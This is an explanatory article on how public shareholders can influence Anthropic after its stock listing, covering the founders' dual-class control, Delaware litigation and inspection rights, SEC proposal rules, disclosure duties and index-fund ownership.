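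Anthropic's founders also started with an unusual degree of control, holding about 61% of the vote and 12.7% of the stock. That 48-point gap is twice the average that Cremers and colleagues found after eight years. If a wide gap causes the later fall in value, Anthropic's value could fall sooner than other companies' did. But unlike founders of a typical dual-class company, Anthropic's cannot choose the whole board, so some of the harm may not follow.

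The findings on age probably apply better to Anthropic than those on returns, because they do not depend much on company size. Founders of large companies can lose touch with their industry just as founders of small ones can, and AI changes faster than most industries. Anthropic will have been listed for seven years in November 2033. By then investors will know whether the seven founders are still at the company, how much stock they have kept and, if the company discloses it, how often the Trust's directors have voted against them.

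## How can public shareholders influence Anthropic?

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. The company warns, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. They can still cast a protest vote, demand some of the board's records, sue, talk to directors or sell their shares.

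| Tool | Who can use it | When | Cost to the holder | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Class A holders | From the first annual meeting, probably in spring 2027 | Almost nothing | Shows directors what outsiders think |
| Shareholder proposal | Class A holders with $25,000 of stock for a year, or less for longer | Probably the 2028 meeting, for buyers in the offering | Small | Fails if the founders oppose it, but may start talks |
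| Inspecting records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Now | Legal fees | Access to board minutes and papers |
| Suing for the company | People who held stock when the harm occurred | After the harm | Often nothing up front | Usually dismissed, but can bring reforms |
| Suing over misleading statements | People who bought stock at too high a price because of them | After the truth comes out | Often nothing up front | Money for those buyers |
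| Talking to directors | Mainly large funds | At any time | Staff time | Depends on the directors |
| Selling | Holders outside a lock-up | At any time | Tax and trading costs | Small unless many sell |

### Why a unanimous protest still loses

After the listing, Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 1.68 billion of them, and other holders own the remaining 6.05 billion. The table shows a general vote in which every other holder opposes the founders.

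| Votes | Number | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share | 7.76 billion | 50.1% |
| Founders' Class A shares | 1.68 billion | 10.8% |
| All other Class A shares | 6.05 billion | 39.1% |

The founders win by about 3.4 billion votes. Investors in the public offering paid $93.5 billion for about 7.3% of the general vote.

A shareholder could nominate a rival candidate for one of the three board seats filled by general vote. SEC rules would require the shareholder to ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Outsiders hold only 39%, so the shareholder would have to ask the founders too.

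Class A holders decide a general vote only if the founders deadlock over the Class F share. According to *description of capital stock*, a prospectus template from the law firm Cooley, they also get a separate class vote on a charter change that harms the powers or special rights of their stock. To cut Class A stock to half a vote per share, for example, Anthropic would need a majority of all outstanding Class A shares. The founders own about 22% of the class, so they would need support from holders of about 36% of the rest. Unvoted shares would count against the change.

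Delaware judges interpret this protection narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the state's Supreme Court held that a class gets no separate vote on a change to rights that belong to shareholders generally, such as the right to sue. A change that improved another class's position without altering the terms of Class A stock might not require a separate vote either.

### Shareholder proposals

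SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder put a proposal of up to 500 words, at the company's expense, in the material the company sends out before its annual meeting. Most proposals are requests that directors may ignore even if shareholders approve them.

To file a proposal under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. At the offering price, these amounts equal about 302, 181 and 25 shares. Shareholders cannot combine their holdings to qualify. Owners of Class N stock, such as Amazon and Google, generally cannot file because their shares carry no vote on the proposal.

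Someone who bought $25,000 of stock in the offering will qualify to submit a shareholder proposal on 20 November 2027, after holding the stock for a year. Proposals are normally due 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. If Anthropic issues its first proxy statement on 10 April 2027, proposals for the 2028 meeting will be due on 12 December 2027, about three weeks after the buyer qualifies. If it issues the statement before about 19 March, the buyer will probably have to wait until the 2029 meeting. Early employees might qualify for the 2027 meeting if the time they held voting stock before the listing counts.

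The SEC may change these rules first. Its chair, Paul Atkins, suggested in October 2025 that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to make non-binding proposals, and the agency put a revision of the rule on its agenda. For the 2025–26 season, its staff stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals out. If a company leaves out a shareholder's proposal, the shareholder may therefore have to sue, which costs far more than writing a proposal.

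The founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a shareholder proposal. A company may exclude a proposal that received too little support in recent years, and the SEC measures support as a percentage of all votes cast, including the founders'. The table shows how much outside support a proposal at Anthropic would need to qualify for resubmission if the founders cast all their votes against it.

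| Earlier votes on the subject in five years | Support needed in the latest vote | Outside support needed if all outsiders vote | If 80% of outside shares vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 13% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 38% | 44% |
| Three or more | 25% | 64% | 74% |

A proposal could therefore win 60% of the outside vote three times and still have too little total support under the SEC's test to be guaranteed a fourth vote.

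Filing a shareholder proposal can be useful even if it has no chance of passing. The sponsor must offer times to meet with the company, and sponsors often withdraw a proposal in return for a promise. Anthropic might, for example, prefer publishing another safety report to spending a month defending its refusal.

### Meta and Alphabet shareholders kept losing

Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have supported proposals that the founders defeated. At Meta, a 2025 proposal to give shares equal votes received 88% of the outside vote but at most about 34% of the total vote, because of Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

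Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of the company's votes. Proposals to give every share an equal vote have won about 30% of all votes in recent years, or more than 60% of the votes the founders do not control, but Alphabet has kept its share structure.

Meta, whose shares already carry unequal votes, plans to create non-voting shares, and a Delaware court has set a January hearing in a dispute over the plan, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The company, then called Facebook, dropped a similar plan in 2017, days before a shareholder challenge to it was due to go to trial.

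Shareholders have also won changes from Alphabet by suing. In 2025 the company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance to settle a suit by investors who blamed its leaders for antitrust violations. These cases suggest that Anthropic's shareholders would get more from a strong lawsuit than from a popular proposal. But a lawsuit needs evidence that someone broke the law, and most disagreements about how to run a company don't involve lawbreaking.

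### Inspecting the board's records

Any shareholder of a Delaware company, however few shares they hold, can ask to inspect certain records. They must have a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating possible wrongdoing. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally see only a fixed list of formal documents, including the charter, recent financial statements, board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. They must describe precisely what they want to see, and the company can require them to keep it confidential. If the company refuses a request, shareholders can go to court, but a small investor's legal costs may exceed the value of their stock.

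Suppose a newspaper reported that Anthropic had released a model despite a failed safety test. A shareholder could ask for the minutes of the board's safety and risk committee and any test results the directors saw. The shareholder would probably not get the safety team's messages, or test results that managers never sent to the board. But if the board's papers did not mention the test, that would be useful evidence that the directors had not supervised the release.

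### Suing directors and founders for the company

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, if directors fail to make a good-faith effort to monitor its most serious risks. Directors of any Delaware company have this duty, and a suit over it, unlike one over the balancing duty, requires no minimum stake.

The leading example concerns Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. A shareholder obtained board records, found no sign that directors had a regular system for monitoring food safety, and sued. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2019. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 Max crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience.

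The risks of advanced AI could be as central to Anthropic's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. But Anthropic already has a committee on safety and risk, so shareholders suing the directors would have to show that the committee barely functioned or that the directors ignored clear warnings. Courts dismiss most such suits.

To sue without leaving the decision to the board, shareholders must also show that at least half of the directors, or four on a full board of seven, could not fairly judge a request to sue. The Trust's directors do not owe their seats to the founders, so they would probably count as fair judges of a claim against the founders. The Trust's control of the board could therefore make it harder for public shareholders to sue the founders, although the same directors could decide to have the company sue.

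Shareholders have a better chance in court when founders gain something that other holders do not, such as a contract between Anthropic and another company the founders own. Before 2025, controlling shareholders who wanted a judge to defer to such a deal generally needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. Delaware's 2025 amendments made either approval enough for most deals. Anthropic could therefore seek approval only from a committee of independent directors, and outside shareholders would lose a vote that used to give them bargaining power. Judges still require both approvals before deferring to a deal in which the controlling shareholders buy everyone else's stock and take the company private. The amendments also protect controlling shareholders from paying damages for mere carelessness.

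Delaware judges can still block a deal that a committee has approved. Founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company, wanted to sell billions of dollars of stock while keeping voting control, as Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* reports. The company said the plan was a fair way to keep them engaged. In autumn 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked the plan, finding a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. The court later allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate review.

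Anthropic's founders can also sell stock without losing control, but they arranged this before the listing and the company disclosed it, so people who bought Class A stock in November 2026 would have trouble objecting. They could challenge a later change in the founders' favour, such as letting one remaining founder keep the Class F share instead of requiring three. The Cloudflare case gives directors on any committee considering such a change a reason to bargain seriously.

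### Suing over misleading safety statements

Investors can also sue for their own losses. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares sold through a registration statement can recover money from the company if that document contained an important false statement, even an innocent one. They have at most three years from the offering to sue.

If the shares were worth $60 when the suit began, someone who bought at the $83 offering price could claim up to $23 per share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day could claim no more, because damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. That buyer might get nothing, because the US Supreme Court ruled in a 2023 case about Slack that investors must show their own shares came from the registration statement. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 315 million other shares from the first day, so people who bought on the exchange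 may not be able to tell which kind they received.

Those buyers can sue under the broader federal law against securities fraud, which also covers later reports, interviews and speeches. They have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money because the truth came out.

Investors' ability to sue over a safety claim therefore depends heavily on its wording. Dario Amodei's promise to take as long as safety required would be a poor basis for a suit unless investors could show that he never meant it. If Anthropic reported that a model had passed every test in its safety policy when it had failed one, investors could check that claim against the record.

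Risk warnings give a company some protection. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of them in Anthropic's filing. But a warning can mislead if it says something might happen when it already has. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC charge that it had warned of misuse of its users' data in this way.

Shareholder suits over false statements encourage accurate statements more than safe products. If Anthropic openly weakened its testing, investors would have no false statement to sue over. If it hid a dangerous release but the share price never fell, investors would have no loss to recover. Anthropic and its insurers would pay most settlements, so people who still owned the stock would bear part of the cost.

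### Limits on where shareholders can sue

A Delaware company can use its charter or bylaws to choose the courts for these disputes. One common clause sends derivative suits to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which has no juries. Another sends claims under the 1933 Act to federal court, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such clauses in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020). Under the sample wording in that case, anyone who buys the stock is treated as agreeing to the restriction.

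Anthropic probably has at least one of these clauses, as most new Delaware companies do. Shareholders should check the charter and bylaws for both before choosing where to sue, because suing in the wrong court can waste months.

The Chancery clause can have a larger effect on a derivative suit under federal law, such as one claiming that directors misled shareholders before a vote. Only federal courts can hear such claims, so requiring shareholders to sue in Chancery may end them. Morris Nichols (2024), a Delaware law firm, notes that two federal appeals courts disagree about whether companies can block federal claims this way. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's home city of San Francisco, has enforced such a clause.

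Shareholders would have had fewer rights if Anthropic had moved to Texas, as SpaceX did. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit, which at Anthropic would be about $33 billion of stock. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that some investors urged both companies to stay because Delaware protected their access to the courts. One of them, Kyle Seeley of the New York State Common Retirement Fund, said that avoiding Texas would address many of their concerns.

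Anthropic stayed in Delaware. Since 2025, the state has required companies that limit where shareholders can bring securities claims to allow those claims in at least one Delaware court, which makes it hard to force them into private arbitration. But Anthropic could leave Delaware later. Under the ordinary rule, the move would need the board's approval and a majority of the votes, which the founders have.

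### What Anthropic now has to disclose

A listed company must publish audited accounts and report important events promptly. Anthropic's first annual report should be due by 31 March 2027. The company must also publish the number of votes for and against each item at a shareholder meeting, so anyone can subtract the founders' votes and see how the other shareholders voted.

Directors and senior executives generally have to report their trades within two business days. Rao (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported in *SEC Form 4* that he used options on 27 November to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each. He sold the same number that day for about $75 million and still had options on another 11.1 million. Investors can use such reports to see whether executives' wealth still depends on the share price.

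Disclosure is most useful together with another tool. A shareholder could compare the annual report with Anthropic's safety documents, ask the board about any difference, and cite both documents in court if the answer proved false. But securities law requires Anthropic to disclose facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, not every safety test, and managers make the first judgment about which facts those are.

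### Talks with the board

Large investment funds often meet directors privately, and at Anthropic the natural contact is Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests asking whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. A fund could also ask who made the decision the last time safety staff objected, and whether anyone's bonus depended on the release date.

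Hastings could answer in general terms, but SEC rules normally stop a company from giving important unpublished information to favoured investors. A fund could not expect to see the results of an unfinished safety test unless it agreed to keep them secret, and even then it could not trade on them.

Since February 2025, SEC staff have also warned that a fund with more than 5% of a company's voting stock may have to file more detailed disclosures if it makes its votes conditional on changes by management. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A stock is about 387 million shares, worth $32 billion at the offering price. Only the largest fund managers are likely to hold that much. Their votes cannot decide an election at Anthropic, so they would lose little by trying to persuade management without attaching conditions to their votes.

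Investors had more bargaining power before the sale, when Anthropic wanted their money. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-backed pension funds, asked the company to delay the offering over safety concerns, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. The group also asked Goldman Sachs, an underwriter, to postpone the offering, and on 10 November it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Eight days later Anthropic enlarged the offering and priced it above the planned range. Enough other investors wanted the shares that the company could ignore the campaign.

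### Index funds and selling

Many people will own Anthropic shares without choosing to, through funds that track a stock index. Once a company joins an index, these funds have to hold roughly the prescribed amount of its stock, whatever the funds' managers think of the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected investors to see new rules for adding companies to indexes applied to SpaceX before Anthropic listed.

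Index funds cannot threaten to sell Anthropic's stock, and they expect to hold it for decades alongside shares in almost every other large company. A serious AI accident could hurt those other holdings, which gives the funds a financial reason to care about harm that Anthropic itself would not pay for. They may not act on it, because they compete on low fees and spend little on overseeing any single company.

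From 2017 to 2023, S&P opposed unequal voting rights by keeping newly listed dual-class companies out of the S&P 500 and related indexes. It then dropped the ban, so future founders have less reason to worry that unequal votes will lose them investment from index funds.

Other investors can sell their shares. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, so selling is also how they would turn their gains into cash.

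Selling shares puts pressure on Anthropic only if it lowers the share price. But if some investors sell for ethical reasons, others can buy as soon as the stock looks cheap. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that investors who avoided companies on principle had barely changed those companies' cost of capital. Selling affects the price more when it persuades other investors that future profits will be lower.

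### Shareholders who want more safety

Shareholders who want Anthropic to be more cautious should appeal to the Trust more than to the founders. Its trustees and directors can slow a release, but they may hesitate if they expect investors to object. If most outside shareholders supported a proposal for more caution, the trustees and directors would see that some of the investors who would lose money from a delay still wanted one.

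The most useful proposal would be one that the Trust's directors could carry out themselves, such as requiring board approval for models above a stated level of risk. If every share voted and 60% of outside votes favoured the proposal, the official result would be only about 23% in favour. Sponsors would need to publish the outside vote prominently, because newspapers might otherwise report a heavy defeat.

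These shareholders could also directly advance their aims by suing over poor monitoring or a false safety claim, and even the threat of a suit can make directors ask for better information. But the shareholders would usually have to wait until something had gone wrong before suing, which would be too late for the worst accidents.

Selling is a poor way for shareholders worried about safety to influence Anthropic, because they can no longer file proposals and the buyers may care less about safety. A worried investor who kept 302 shares for a year could at least question the company in front of every other shareholder.

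### Shareholders who want more profit

Shareholders who want fewer delays in model releases can use the same proposal rules. They might ask Anthropic to publish the revenue it lost each time it held back a model. They are more likely to persuade the founders and employees, who would share in the gains from earlier releases, than the Trust.

An activist hedge fund normally buys a stake, publishes its complaints and threatens to replace directors. At Anthropic it could do all of this, but it could not actually replace the directors. It would also have a weak case if it sued them for putting the public benefit ahead of profit, because they may lawfully do so. It would have a much stronger case if the company had promised investors a release date that managers already knew they would miss.

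Public shareholders' strongest tool is the share price, which they can influence without organising. If a delay looks likely to reduce profits, investors will pay less for the stock. A danger to the public lowers the price only if investors expect it to cost Anthropic money through lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. The market therefore puts more pressure on Anthropic to avoid expensive caution than to avoid harm that other people would bear.

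The two groups will sometimes want the same thing, as they apparently did when Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay. They are more likely to disagree over a delay of many months, especially if a competitor releases a similar model first and nothing goes wrong.
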